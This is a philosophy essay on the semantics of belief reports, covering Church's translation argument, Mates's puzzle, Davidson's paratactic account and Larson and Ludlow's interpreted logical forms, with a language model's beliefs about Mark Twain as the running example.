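Alonzo Church thought that a single argument could refute every account that puts sentences in the place of propositions. He published it in 1950 with Carnap as his main target, following a suggestion by C. H. Langford. The argument compares a belief report and its metalinguistic analysis with their translations into another language:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
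| Report | The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. | Le modèle croit que Mark Twain a écrit *Huckleberry Finn*. |
| Analysis | The model believes "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*". | Le modèle croit « Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* ». |

The quoted words stay in English because the analysis is about an English sentence, and its translation should be about the same sentence. Church's reasoning is then:

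1. If the metalinguistic account is right, the English report and the English analysis have the same meaning.
2. Each French sentence has the same meaning as the English sentence it translates.
3. So if the account is right, the French report and the French analysis have the same meaning.
4. But they convey different meanings to the reader in Lyon, who knows no English.
5. So the account is wrong.

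She learns from the French report who the model thinks wrote the book, whereas she learns from the French analysis only that the model believes some English sentence. She will recognise the names in that sentence, but for all she knows, it means that Twain hated *Huckleberry Finn*.

The argument doesn't depend on a second language, and we can make the same point in English. Church later described translation as a useful device for separating what is essential to a statement's meaning from accidents of how a particular language expresses it. Suppose we know that the model believes the English sentence "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*". To infer that it believes that Mark Twain wrote the book, we also need to know what the sentence means in English, and English speakers could have used "wrote" to mean "burned". Church conceded that this objection would disappear if "English" were defined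 as the language with certain rules of meaning. But Feldman thinks English clearly could have had different rules, and if so, "English" doesn't mean "the language with these rules".

Feldman also argues that if nobody had ever spoken English, the reader in Lyon could still have believed that Mark Twain wrote the book, but it seems there would have been no English sentence for her to be related to. Sententialists can avoid this problem by saying that sentences are abstract objects, which exist whether or not anyone uses them, but many sententialists turned to sentences to avoid abstract objects.

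### Does an analysis have to preserve meaning?

Carnap could reject Church's argument because he required an analysis only to be logically equivalent to the original, not synonymous with it. Quine claimed even less, only that a belief report and his version of it systematically agree in truth value, and he doubted that there was any clear notion of sameness of meaning. Church's argument does not refute Quine's claim. But if agreement in truth value is all Quine offers, he has not told us what a belief report means.

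The weaker standard also causes trouble when one belief report contains another. One example is "The reader in Lyon believes that the model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*." If we replace the inner report with Carnap's analysis, we attribute to the reader a belief about an English sentence, which she doesn't have. Davidson suggested analysing the outer report first and leaving the inner one unanalysed inside the quotation marks. Feldman objects that this blocks some good inferences. If Ann also believes that the model believes that Mark Twain wrote the book, then there is something that Ann and the reader both believe the model believes. We can't draw that conclusion if the words we need are inside a quotation.

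### Can we translate the quoted words?

Another reply is that the quoted words need not stay in English. Translators of novels translate the dialogue, even though it is in quotation marks. If we translate the analysis in the same way, it becomes "Le modèle croit « Mark Twain a écrit *Huckleberry Finn* »", which the reader in Lyon can understand.

Feldman isn't convinced. No translator putting "'Grass is green' is an English sentence" into French would translate the quoted words. Even if translating a quotation is sometimes good practice, the original and the translation are not synonymous, because one is about an English sentence and the other is about a French sentence.

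In *Lifting the church-ban on quotational analysis*, Olders and Sas (2001) give a different reason for translating the quotation. They argue that we often use and mention quoted words at the same time, and that we do so in the metalinguistic analysis of a belief report. If they are right, Church had no reason to insist that the words stay in English. But words we use contribute their ordinary meanings, so this reply makes content part of the report again.

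### Felappi's reply

Felappi argues that Church's conclusion doesn't follow even if his translations are correct. She points out that quotation marks display the words between them, and that people can't help understanding words in a language they know. This is why polite people avoid quoting swear words, even though a quoted swear word only names the word. She contrasts quotation with a code in which numbers stand for letters, so that "13\*1\*18\*25" names the name "Mary" and a hearer has to work out which name that is.

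Suppose two English speakers are told, 'The model wrote: "Mark Twain a écrit *Huckleberry Finn*"', and only one of them knows French. Both understand the English sentence, but only the French speaker learns what the model claimed. The sentence refers to the same things for both of them, so what a sentence conveys can differ between people even when what it refers to does not.

Translators therefore have to choose between keeping the reference to the English sentence and telling the reader in Lyon what the model believes, which requires referring to a French sentence instead. According to the sententialist, the French analysis in Church's argument takes the first option and the French report takes the second. The two French sentences are therefore bound to convey different things to her, but this doesn't show that the two English sentences refer to different things.

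Felappi credits L. Meckler with the same solution in 1956 and says Stephen Leeds suggested something similar in 1979, though both drew conclusions different from hers. Nathan Salmon has objected to this sort of defence on the grounds that Church's argument concerns what the sentences themselves encode, not what people can infer from them using their knowledge of a language. Felappi answers that Church's own evidence is about what the sentences convey to a speaker, which depends partly on which languages the speaker knows.

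I think Felappi's reply succeeds against the argument as Church stated it, but not against the version that uses only English. That version depends on whether being related to a string of words, whatever they mean, is enough for the model to have a belief about Twain, not on what anyone learns from a sentence. To answer it, a sententialist has to build the meaning of the words into either the sentence or the relation.

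Felappi's observation also helps explain how pronouns work in belief reports. In "The model believes that Ann is hungry, so it sent her a recipe," the word "her" refers to Ann. Kent Bach found it mysterious how a pronoun could do this if "Ann" in the that-clause doesn't refer to Ann. But "she" also refers to Ann in 'When the model printed "Ann is hungry", she laughed', where the name is inside a quotation. Felappi suggests that a hearer who understands the quoted name will think of Ann, and the pronoun can then refer to her as if someone had pointed at her.

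### Knowing that a report is true without knowing what is believed

Stephen Schiffer's objection relies on the claim that nobody can know that someone believes that S without knowing what that person believes. Suppose an engineer tells the reader in Lyon, in French, that the model believes the English sentence "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*". She trusts him, so she now knows that the model believes that sentence. On the metalinguistic account, this is all it means to say that the model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, so she should know that too. But she doesn't know what the model believes, so on Schiffer's view she doesn't know that it believes that Twain wrote the book.

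Felappi accepts this consequence but tries to show that it is harmless. In an ordinary belief report, the that-clause has to be in the same language as the rest of the sentence. "The model believes that Mark Twain a écrit *Huckleberry Finn*" is not grammatical English. So people who understand a report will normally understand its that-clause too, and will know what the believer believes. The reader in Lyon is an exception only because the engineer quoted a foreign sentence to her.

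A propositionalist could still say that contents handle this exception better. Felappi replies with a case that is awkward for contents. Mary, who knows nothing about particle physics, hears Professor Higgs say in a lecture that the Standard Model rests on the existence of Higgs's boson. She takes him to be sincere, so she thinks that he believes it, but it is unclear whether she has grasped the proposition that he believes.

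Some philosophers say that we can grasp a proposition just by having words for it, even if we don't understand them. But if Mary can grasp a proposition through Higgs's words, the reader in Lyon can grasp one through the English sentence, and then the reader does know what the model believes. If words alone are not enough, it is hard to see how Mary can think that Higgs believes the proposition. Perhaps she only has a belief about his words. But if she then studied physics for years and became an expert, she would at some point have to swap that belief for one about a proposition, and any choice of when this happened seems arbitrary. A sententialist can say that she had the same belief all along and gradually came to understand it.

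Mary's situation isn't unusual. Someone who asks a model about particle physics can correctly report what it believes without understanding much of the report.

Ludwig (2020, first appeared 2014) argues in *Propositions and higher-order attitude attributions* that propositional accounts face a problem parallel to Schiffer's. The reader in Lyon can know that the model believes the proposition expressed by the English sentence "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*". The that-clause in the belief report names the same proposition. If the clause only names it, she knows that the model believes that Mark Twain wrote the book, but she still doesn't know what it believes. As Felappi notes, a Fregean can reply that the two ways of naming the proposition have different senses, and Ludwig admits that he has no decisive argument against this. But he argues that the less standard solutions open to propositionalists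 have parallels that sententialists can use.

Even if the Fregean reply works, Ludwig's case weakens Schiffer's objection, because a name for a content can be as uninformative as a name for a sentence. We learn what the model believes by understanding the words of the that-clause, whether the clause names a sentence or a content.

### Mates's puzzle

Carnap and Church both let synonyms replace each other in belief reports. In 1950, Benson Mates argued that even this can turn a true sentence into a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* illustrates his puzzle with "lawyer" and "attorney", which it treats as synonyms:

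- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy.

The sentence without "attorneys" seems true, but the one with "attorneys" seems false, because some philosophers do have the doubt in question. They think that synonyms are not always interchangeable in belief reports. Even if they are wrong, the fact that they doubt it is enough for exchanging the synonyms to change the sentence's truth value.

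If synonyms have the same sense, this is a problem for Fregean contents as well as for Carnap. A stricter sententialism, on which the exact words always matter, might accommodate some philosophers' doubts, but then Ann and the reader in Lyon could not share a belief about Twain. That is a lot to give up to accommodate those doubts.

Church thought the doubters had misdescribed their doubt. He used the synonyms "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days". German has no single word for a fortnight, so when we translate Mates's two sentences literally into German, we get the same sentence twice. "Mates doubts the one but does not doubt the other" then becomes a contradiction. Since translating a true claim can't make it false, Mates can't have the doubt he says he has. According to Church, his doubt is about English phrases, namely whether everyone who satisfies "x believes that it lasted less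 than a fortnight" also satisfies "x believes that it lasted less than a period of fourteen days".

Church didn't think German was less expressive here, since German also lacks a word for a period of fifty-four days and six hours, and nobody considers that a deficiency. So he used translation to argue both that ordinary beliefs are not about words and that Mates's doubt is about words.

Tyler Burge objected that the doubt about words brings back the original doubt. It is a truism that someone satisfies "x is an attorney" if and only if she is an attorney, and likewise for "lawyer". So someone who doubts that whoever satisfies "x is a lawyer" satisfies "x is an attorney" should also doubt that lawyers are attorneys. Church thinks nobody can doubt that lawyers are attorneys, because it amounts to doubting that lawyers are lawyers.

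The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Burge's truisms depend on what "lawyer" and "attorney" mean in English. Someone who doesn't know those meanings can't infer the claim about lawyers from the claim about words. Church found the same gap between believing an English sentence and believing what it means.

The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't fully solve the puzzle. Church assumed that the doubters knew English well enough to know what "fortnight" means. So they have the information they supposedly lack, and according to the encyclopedia, Church never explained how a competent speaker could have the doubt about words.

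### What does the translation argument refute?

Church's argument works against the view that a belief report means the same as a statement that names a sentence and leaves open what the sentence means. "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" does not leave this open. But the argument doesn't show that the that-clause must name a proposition. The report could instead relate the model to words together with their interpretation, as in an interpreted logical form, or to the reporter's own utterance, as in Davidson's paratactic account.

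The argument also has no implications for how a model will answer questions in French, because Church translated belief reports, not questions to the believer. If a model says that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* when asked in English but denies it when asked in French, we may be unsure which belief to attribute to it. But "Le modèle croit que Mark Twain a écrit *Huckleberry Finn*" is still a correct translation of "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*."

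## What is an interpreted logical form, and does it combine words and content?

An interpreted logical form, or ILF, is the syntactic tree of a clause in which each node is paired with its referent if it has exactly one. Church's argument does not rule out ILFs. The theory of ILFs grew out of a programme that Donald Davidson began in the 1960s, and its method and some of its difficulties come from him.

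### Davidson's theory of truth

In 1967, Davidson proposed that a theory of truth could be the core of a theory of meaning (Lepore and Loewer 1989, *You Can Say That Again*). He meant the kind of theory that the logician Alfred Tarski had devised for formal languages. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, counts Davidson's programme among the few novel approaches to meaning of the later twentieth century.

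Such a theory has to entail, for every sentence of a language, a statement of when that sentence is true, using a finite vocabulary and a finite number of rules. According to *On Saying That* (Davidson, 1968), this is because creatures with finite powers understand a language even though it has indefinitely many sentences.

A theory for a tiny part of English shows how this works. The notation comes from Larson and Ludlow's *Interpreted Logical Forms* (1993). "Val(x, e)" means that x is a value of the expression e, and t is the value of a true sentence. S, NP, VP and V stand for sentence, noun phrase, verb phrase and verb, and "iff" means "if and only if".

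- Val(t, [S NP VP]) iff, for some x, Val(x, NP) and Val(x, VP).
- Val(x, [VP V NP]) iff, for some y, Val((x, y), V) and Val(y, NP).
- Val(x, "Mark Twain") iff x = Mark Twain.
- Val(x, "Samuel Clemens") iff x = Samuel Clemens.
- Val(x, "Huckleberry Finn") iff x = *Huckleberry Finn*.
- Val((x, y), "wrote") iff x wrote y.

A phrase with only one part has the same value as that part. (Larson and Ludlow also make values relative to sequences of objects, which they need for variables, but we can ignore this for sentences about named people and books.)

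From these axioms we can prove that "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" is true iff Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. This looks trivial only because the theory is in the same language as the sentence. With axioms for French words, we could prove an informative statement in English of when a French sentence is true. The six axioms cover nine sentences, including the false "*Huckleberry Finn* wrote Mark Twain", and a few more axioms for "and", "or" and "not" would extend them to infinitely many.

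Now suppose we add "believes". The clause after it is a sentence, and the only value these axioms can give a sentence is t. If the truth of a belief report depended only on that value, a model that believed one truth would believe them all. If it depended on the values of the separate words, "Samuel Clemens" could replace "Mark Twain" without changing the report's truth, because both names have the same man as their value. We also can't write a separate axiom for each that-clause, because there are infinitely many.

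Davidson presents this as a paradox about reports of what people say. The words after "said that" must have structure, or no finite theory could cover them, but the usual consequences of that structure don't follow. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) notes that from "Galileo said that the earth moves" we can't infer that he said the third planet from the sun moves. Davidson adds that predicates cause the same trouble as names. "Is an inferior planet" is true of the same things as "is identical with Venus or with Mercury", but we can't swap them in a report of what someone said.

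He considered putting the words after "said that" in hidden quotation marks. On most accounts, a quotation is a name without significant parts, and a language with infinitely many such names can't have a finite truth theory. We could instead treat a quotation as a description that spells out the sentence letter by letter. But this analysis, like Quine's, has to mention English, so it faces a translation problem much like the one Church found.

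Frege's senses don't fit the programme either, because on his theory an expression can refer to infinitely many things depending on where it occurs, and no rule derives its reference in more complex contexts from its reference in simpler ones. Davidson admitted that a simplified theory with two levels, ordinary referents and senses, would be technically adequate, but he objected that meanings aren't definite enough to be entities.

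Suppose a man says that there is a hippopotamus in his refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish and has a wrinkled skin, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. After enough of this, we should report that he said there was an orange in the refrigerator. But Davidson thinks that in a range of cases nothing settles whether the man has strange beliefs about hippopotamuses or uses the word differently from us. Two reports that aren't synonymous can then be equally correct, which is hard to explain if each report names one precise meaning.

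### The paratactic account

"Whistler said that" can be a complete sentence, and Davidson took this as his clue. On his paratactic account, as Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, sets it out, "Galileo said that the Earth moves" is really two sentences: "Galileo said that. The Earth moves." The word "that" points to the reporter's own utterance of the second sentence. The report is true if something Galileo uttered says the same thing as this utterance, a relation that Davidson called *samesaying*. Our example would become:

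> The model believes that. Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.

The second sentence has its usual structure, and its words have their usual referents. But it isn't part of the first sentence, so replacing a name in it has no logical consequences for the first. If the reporter uses "Samuel Clemens" instead, "that" points to a different utterance, which may not match what the model believes. The account also avoids Church's objection, because a French report points to a French utterance, which the reader in Lyon can understand.

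Davidson's account is less convincing about belief than about speech. Samesaying relates two utterances, but Ann can believe that Mark Twain wrote the book without ever having said so. Davidson analysed only "say", and Lepore and Loewer extended his analysis to verbs such as "believe". That extension requires something other than an utterance for the reporter's words to match.

Some reports also can't be split into two sentences without changing their meaning. In "Every model believes that it is helpful", the pronoun "it" depends on "every model" and doesn't refer to any particular model. Splitting the report into "Every model believes that. It is helpful" breaks this connection.

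Biro's objection concerns tense. If the model believed yesterday that Ann was hungry, an ordinary report puts both verbs in the past. English speakers adjust the tense of the that-clause to match the main verb, but they can't adjust a separate sentence this way. Biro argues that a paratactic report therefore misreports the speaker, so the two utterances fail to say the same thing.

Another difficulty is that whether two utterances samesay may depend partly on what a reporter needs to convey, as the hippopotamus case suggests. Cresswell (2000), in *How Do We Know What Galileo Said?*, concludes that samesaying belongs to pragmatics, the study of how people use sentences, rather than semantics. If so, Davidson used a pragmatic notion in what was meant to be a theory of truth conditions.

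### Larson and Ludlow's theory

Richard Larson and Peter Ludlow kept Davidson's kind of truth theory but put the clause back inside the sentence. They built on earlier suggestions by Gilbert Harman, James Higginbotham and Gabriel Segal that a belief report relates the believer to an ILF. Their theory adds two axioms to the ones above:

- **Clause axiom:** Val(x, [VP V S]) iff, for some y, Val((x, y), V) and y = the ILF of S.
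- **Verb axiom:** Val((x, y), "believes") iff x believes y.

The verb axiom treats "believes" as an ordinary relation, like "wrote". The ILF comes from the clause axiom, so it appears with any verb that takes a clause, such as "believes", "thinks" or "claims".

To define the ILF, let α be the whole clause and β any part of it, including α itself. We assume that α is true and ask which values for β we can prove from that assumption and the axioms.

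1. If we can prove exactly one value x for β:
   - when β is a word, its ILF is the pair (β, x);
   - when β is a phrase of category γ, its ILF is a tree with (γ, x) at the top and the ILFs of β's parts below.
2. If there is no such value:
   - when β is a word, its ILF is just (β);
   - when β is a phrase of category γ, its ILF has (γ) at the top and the ILFs of its parts below.

This is a recursive definition, because it builds the ILF of a phrase from the ILFs of its parts.

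We can now derive the truth conditions of "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*." For simplicity, we treat "the model" as a name for one particular model. The word "that" has no meaning of its own in this theory.

1. By the sentence axiom, the report is true iff something is a value of both "the model" and "believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*".
2. The only value of "the model" is the model.
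3. By the clause axiom, the model is a value of the verb phrase iff, for some y, Val((the model, y), "believes") and y is the ILF of "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*".
4. By the verb axiom, Val((the model, y), "believes") iff the model believes y.
5. So the report is true iff the model believes the ILF of "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*".

To find that ILF, we assume that the embedded clause is true and work downwards. Let m be the man and h the novel.

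6. By assumption, the value of the clause is t.
7. By the sentence axiom, something is a value of both "Mark Twain" and "wrote *Huckleberry Finn*". The only value of "Mark Twain" is m, so m is a value of the verb phrase too.
8. By the axiom for verb phrases with an object, there is some y such that (m, y) is a value of "wrote" and y is a value of "Huckleberry Finn". The only value of "Huckleberry Finn" is h, so (m, h) is a value of "wrote".

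We can't prove any other values from these axioms, so every node has exactly one. Attaching the values to the nodes gives us this tree:

```
                       (S, t)
          ┌───────────────┴───────────────┐
       (NP, m)                         (VP, m)
          │                   ┌───────────┴───────────┐
   (Mark Twain, m)       (V, (m, h))               (NP, h)
                              │                       │
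                       (wrote, (m, h))      (Huckleberry Finn, h)
```

The report is true iff the model believes this object.

The tree for "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" has the node (Samuel Clemens, m) in place of (Mark Twain, m) and is otherwise the same. Both names refer to the man m, but the trees are different objects because one node differs. The model can therefore believe one and not the other, as Frege's puzzle seems to require.

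The theory can also make the two reports equivalent. Larson and Ludlow assume that a name can move out of the that-clause in a sentence's logical form. The result is roughly "Samuel Clemens is such that the model believes that he wrote *Huckleberry Finn*." The name leaves behind a variable whose value is m, as "Mark Twain" would. This corresponds to the *de re* reading in Haas's system. Verbs can't move this way, so the theory has no parallel reading on which "authored" can replace "wrote".

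### False beliefs, missing referents and pronunciation

The tree has t at the top even if the belief is false. If Ann believes that Nathaniel Hawthorne wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, we build the ILF by assuming that he did. The node for "wrote" then contains the pair of Hawthorne and the novel, although he didn't write it. Similarly, a model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is related to a tree containing the real tower and the real city.

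Assuming that the clause is true also picks out one value for the verb. Outside this clause, "wrote" has a huge number of values, one for every pair of an author and something that author wrote. The only pair we can derive from the assumption is the one relevant to the clause.

When we can't prove that a word has a unique value, its node in the tree contains only the word. "Orpheus" names nobody, so its node in the tree for "Orpheus performed" is just (Orpheus). This solves the problem that Timmy's belief about the Tooth Fairy posed for Russellian contents, because he can be related to a tree that contains the words "the Tooth Fairy" without a referent.

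Words can also lack a unique value in clauses about real things. If Max believes that some starlet performed, he need not have a particular starlet in mind, so "some", "starlet" and "performed" all enter the tree as bare words. Negation has a similar effect. Ann believes that it is not the case that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. If we assume this is true, we can't prove any value for "wrote". The names in the tree are still paired with the man and the book, but the verb is a bare word.

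Two names without referents can differ in an interpreted logical form only as words. Larson and Ludlow imagine a language with two empty names that both sound like "Cerberus", one for a mythical three-headed dog and one for a talking aardvark. John may believe that one of these creatures talks and not the other. Since neither name has a referent that would make the trees for the two beliefs different, the theory has to count the names as two different words.

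Syntactic trees, as linguists understand them, include information about how words sound. Two ILFs can therefore differ only in pronunciation. In Larson and Ludlow's example, Jason comes from New York and doesn't know the Boston accent. "Jason believes that Harvard is a fine school" might be true if the reporter pronounces "Harvard" as Jason would, and false if the reporter says "Hahvahd". A model that only reads text can't be confused by an accent, but an unfamiliar spelling of a name might cause a similar failure.

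The grouping of words also matters, so "Max believes that old men and women are vulnerable" corresponds to two trees, one in which "old" applies to both men and women and one in which it applies only to men. Ambiguous words get separate entries in the lexicon, so "bank" meaning the side of a river and "bank" meaning a financial institution are different words in the tree. This answers the objection that "Ann is at the bank" doesn't determine which belief we are reporting.

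### How much content is in the tree?

An ILF can distinguish beliefs that a quoted sentence can't. "Arnold believes that he works out" contains the same words whether "he" refers to Hans or Franz, but the trees are different because one contains Hans and the other Franz. The same goes for "The model believes that she is hungry", said once about Ann and once about the reader in Lyon.

This also changes the outcome of Church's argument. A French speaker can describe the tree above without changing it, because it contains the man himself, whatever a theorist calls him. Larson and Ludlow compare this to astronomy, where the distance to the Moon is the same whether we call it "the Moon" or "Luna". Suppose an engineer draws the tree for the reader in Lyon and tells her in French which man m is and which novel h is. She now knows that the model has a belief about Twain and *Huckleberry Finn*, even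 though the words in the tree are English. She could learn this from a quoted English sentence only by understanding the words.

But she doesn't yet know what the model believes about them. From the node (wrote, (m, h)), she learns that the English word "wrote" relates the man to the novel if the clause is true, but not that the word means writing. If English speakers had used "wrote" to mean "burned", we would have assumed that Twain burned the novel and ended up with the same tree. The tree specifies which things the belief is about, but it represents what the model believes about them only through the word "wrote".

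Larson and Ludlow deliberately excluded relations, such as writing, from the tree so that the only non-linguistic objects in ILFs would be those the theory already needs for ordinary sentences. They also argue that we can identify people without relying on names, whereas our grasp of when two properties are the same seems no stronger than our grasp of the words for them.

They could reply that a word with a different meaning is a different word, as with the two entries for "bank". The English "wrote" and the imaginary "wrote" that means "burned" would then produce different trees. This would answer Church's objection, but only by making a word's meaning part of what identifies the word. The theory combines names with what they stand for, but it leaves nearly all of the content of verbs and other predicates to the words themselves.

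Even for names, a word and its referent are sometimes not enough to distinguish one belief from another. In a case adapted from Kripke, Ralph knows a flamboyant conductor called Paderewski and a reclusive neighbour called Paderewski, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. He may believe that Paderewski is shy when he thinks of the neighbour, but not when he thinks of the conductor. The name and the man are the same both times. Larson and Ludlow propose that there are two names here that sound alike and refer to the same man. Mark Richard had objected to a similar idea on the grounds that "Paderewski" is unambiguous in our shared language. Larson and Ludlow can reply that a reporter's language has room for two such names, but we want them because Ralph is confused, not because of anything in English.

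In a related case, someone points at Venus at dusk and says, "Max believes that that planet ...", then waits until morning, points at Venus again and finishes, "... is that planet." The speaker seems to be crediting Max with a discovery, but someone who said the same sentence quickly would be crediting him with a trivial belief. The words and the planet are the same either way, so Larson and Ludlow add the act of pointing to the value of "that planet".

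ILFs make more distinctions than most reporters want. The four clauses used earlier to compare theories of content all differ in ILF from "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*". The Clemens clause has a different name, the passive and the clause about primes have different structures, and the French clause has French words. According to the strict version of the theory, "The model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and its French translation are never logically equivalent. Larson and Ludlow leave the question of why either report is normally acceptable to a theory of how people use reports. Ludlow's *Interpreted Logical Forms, Belief Attribution, and the Dynamic Lexicon* (2000) develops a dynamic approach to belief attribution.

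Feldman's objection about a world without English seems to apply to these trees too. Larson and Ludlow think worries of this kind confuse two claims. If English didn't exist, the English sentence "Galileo believed that the Earth moves" would have no truth conditions. It doesn't follow that Galileo would have had no such belief, because their theory is about sentences containing "believes", not about beliefs. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain what it takes for Galileo to stand in the belief relation to a tree of English words. Carnap's later account had a similar gap.

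### Problems with the 1993 definition

As printed, the definition of an ILF doesn't always produce the trees that Larson and Ludlow wanted. For example, the report "Ann believes that the model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" requires the ILF of "the model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*", so we assume that this clause is true. But the model could believe this even if Twain hadn't written the book, so we can't prove from our assumption that the innermost clause is true or that (m, h) is a value of "wrote". By the definition, the nodes for that clause and its verb should have no values. Yet when Larson and Ludlow draw the tree for a nested report like this, they give the innermost clause the value t and its verb a pair of objects, as if we had assumed that the clause was true.

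False identity claims produce another unwanted result. One example is "The model believes that Mark Twain is Herman Melville." If we assume that the embedded clause is true, we can prove that both Twain and Melville are values of "Mark Twain". Since they are different men, the name has no unique value and enters the tree as a bare word. The report should be about Twain and Melville, but its ILF contains neither of them.

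A published critique of the theory proves that the 1993 definition is faulty and offers an alternative that matches what Larson and Ludlow intended. It then shows that the corrected definition implies that a believer doesn't know his own mind. No intuition supports this result, and it would be especially awkward for an account of self-reports, so the critique proposes a third definition to avoid it. These repairs change how the trees are built, and someone could accept them and still hold that belief relates a believer to an ILF.

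The philosopher Lenny Clapp raises a more basic objection. He argues that Larson and Ludlow's theory and Higginbotham's related theory each violate constraints of Davidson's programme. In Larson and Ludlow's case, a strict follower of Davidson might object to the clause axiom. In the simple truth theory, the value of a phrase depends on the values of its parts. Under the clause axiom, however, the value of "believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" depends on the clause's ILF and not on its value, which is only t. Larson and Ludlow concede this in a note, though in another they claim that all their axioms respect the principle that values depend on the values of parts.

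Because the definition also refers to what we can prove from the axioms, the truth of a belief report depends partly on what we can prove in a particular semantic theory. The axiom for "wrote", by contrast, is only about who wrote what.

Larson and Ludlow can fairly answer that they have kept much of what Davidson wanted. Their theory has a finite number of axioms, names keep their ordinary referents inside belief reports, and the ILF of a clause depends only on its parts and how they fit together. But they have given up the idea that a that-clause contributes only its ordinary value.

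Higginbotham's version faces a different objection. It relates believers to ILFs by similarity, which makes it easier for reports in different words to agree. But Davidson accepted Tarski's requirement that a truth theory use no undefined semantic notions, and "similar" looks like such a notion if it means "similar in content". Davidson's own notion of samesaying seems to have the same problem.

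## What can paraphrase and translation tests show about the meaning of a report?

If different words make different objects of belief, how can two reports in different words ever give the same belief? Larson and Ludlow raise this problem for their own theory with two reports about Galileo:

- Galileo believed the Earth moves.
- Galileo believed the Earth is nonstationary.

On the strict version of the theory, these two reports and a German one would all have different truth conditions. But anyone reporting what Galileo thought would normally treat the three as interchangeable.

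Experiments on models raise the same problem. A tester who rewords a question and gets a different answer may have found an inconsistency in the model's beliefs, or may have asked about a different belief. To tell which, we need a criterion for when two clauses specify the same belief.

### Similar trees

James Higginbotham's solution was to relax the relation between the believer and the tree. Larson and Ludlow express the idea as a new axiom for the verb:

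- Val((x, y), "believes") iff x believes some ILF similar to y.

Under the axiom, Galileo only has to believe a tree similar to the one that the reporter's clause determines. If the trees for "the Earth moves" and "the Earth is nonstationary" are similar, one belief can make both reports true. The axiom also helps with believers who don't know English. When someone says that a dog thinks it's time for a walk, the English tree only has to resemble something in how the dog represents the world.

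Similarity depends on which features are compared, so the axiom needs a list of them. If the list contains only the objects in the trees, "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" are similar. If it contains only the words, these sentences are not similar, but "She is hungry" said of Ann is similar to "She is hungry" said of the reader in Lyon. Both choices are useful. Larson and Ludlow imagine two men with different favourite actresses, each of whom believes that his favourite actress will win an Oscar. For some purposes we would say that they believe the same thing.

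But comparing objects alone can't be enough. These trees contain people and books but no relations such as writing, so the trees for "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and "Mark Twain hated *Huckleberry Finn*" contain exactly the same objects. A model that believed he wrote it would count as believing that he hated it. To avoid this without requiring the same verb, the theory has to include the verb's meaning in its list of features. It then relies on sameness of meaning, which similarity was supposed to explain.

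The axiom also works best if "similar" means having exactly the same listed features. If it means only a close resemblance, each of ten paraphrases may be similar to the one before while the tenth is far from the original. A tester who generates paraphrases from other paraphrases can end up asking a different question through small changes.

Davidson's samesaying has the same role as similarity, but it relates utterances rather than trees. A case from Larson and Ludlow suggests that their theory needs such a relation even when the words are identical. Max and John watch the space shuttle come in to land, and each points at it and says, "That is the space shuttle." It seems true that John said what Max said, but Larson and Ludlow include the act of pointing in the tree, so the two men are related to different trees.

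### Segal's objection

Gabriel Segal argued in 1989 that the similarity axiom uses a verb that English doesn't have. Larson and Ludlow explain his argument with an invented language, English\*, which is like English except for the verb "kick". In English\*, to kick someone is to do what we would call kicking something that resembles that person. If Smith resembles Jones, and somebody kicks Jones but not Smith, speakers of English\* can truly say "Someone kicked Smith."

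Suppose a semanticist who speaks only English\* writes this axiom for her verb:

- Val((x, y), "kicks") iff x kicks something that resembles y.

The axiom looks right to us because we read "kicks" on the right-hand side as our own verb, but she can't read it that way. In her language, the axiom makes "Someone kicked Smith" mean that someone kicked something that resembles something that resembles Smith. She could introduce a technical verb, "kicks+", and explain what it means. Or she could write "x kicks y", since her own verb already includes the resemblance.

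Segal thinks English speakers are in her position with "believes". In his view, someone who believes one tree also believes the trees similar to it, so our verb already allows for rewording. The "believes" on the right-hand side of the similarity axiom would have to be a stricter verb, "believes+", which relates a person to one exact tree. We can easily say what "kicks+" means, because English has a word for it. Segal doubts anyone can say what "believes+" means, so he recommends going back to the simple axiom, on which a pair (x, y) is a value of "believes" iff x believes y.

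Lederman (2022), in *Fregeanism, sententialism, and scope*, mentions a popular form of sententialism on which to believe something is to accept a translation of it, where accepting is a relation to a representation in one's own mind. The stricter verb, "believes+", could express that relation. Applying it to a language model would require saying which of the model's internal states count as accepted, which is itself a substantial problem.

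If Segal is right that anyone who believes a tree also believes all similar trees, then similar reports will have the same truth value even under the simple axiom. This would be due to the nature of belief, since the semantics doesn't make the reports logically equivalent.

### What the hearer wants to know

Larson and Ludlow accept Segal's recommendation and conclude that the two reports about Galileo always differ in content. They say it is a matter of usage whether someone can use both to report the same belief. In their sketch, speakers rely on tacit knowledge of what beliefs are like and how they lead to action, of what a particular hearer wants from a report, and of which expressions will provide it.

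One example concerns Venus, which people call both the Morning Star and the Evening Star. Someone who wants to learn from an astronomer how far away Venus is won't care which name a report of the astronomer's beliefs uses. The name may matter a lot to someone who wants to know whether the astronomer will point a telescope at a patch of the dawn sky, because the astronomer may not know that the two "stars" are one planet. The speaker works out how finely the hearer needs to distinguish the astronomer's beliefs, and the two settle on words for the distinctions. Psychologists call this convergence on shared names in conversation entrainment.

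The same applies to our model, which answers yes when asked whether Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and no when asked whether Samuel Clemens did. A student who wants to know who wrote the book can use a report with either name, but an engineer predicting the model's answers needs to know which name is in the question.

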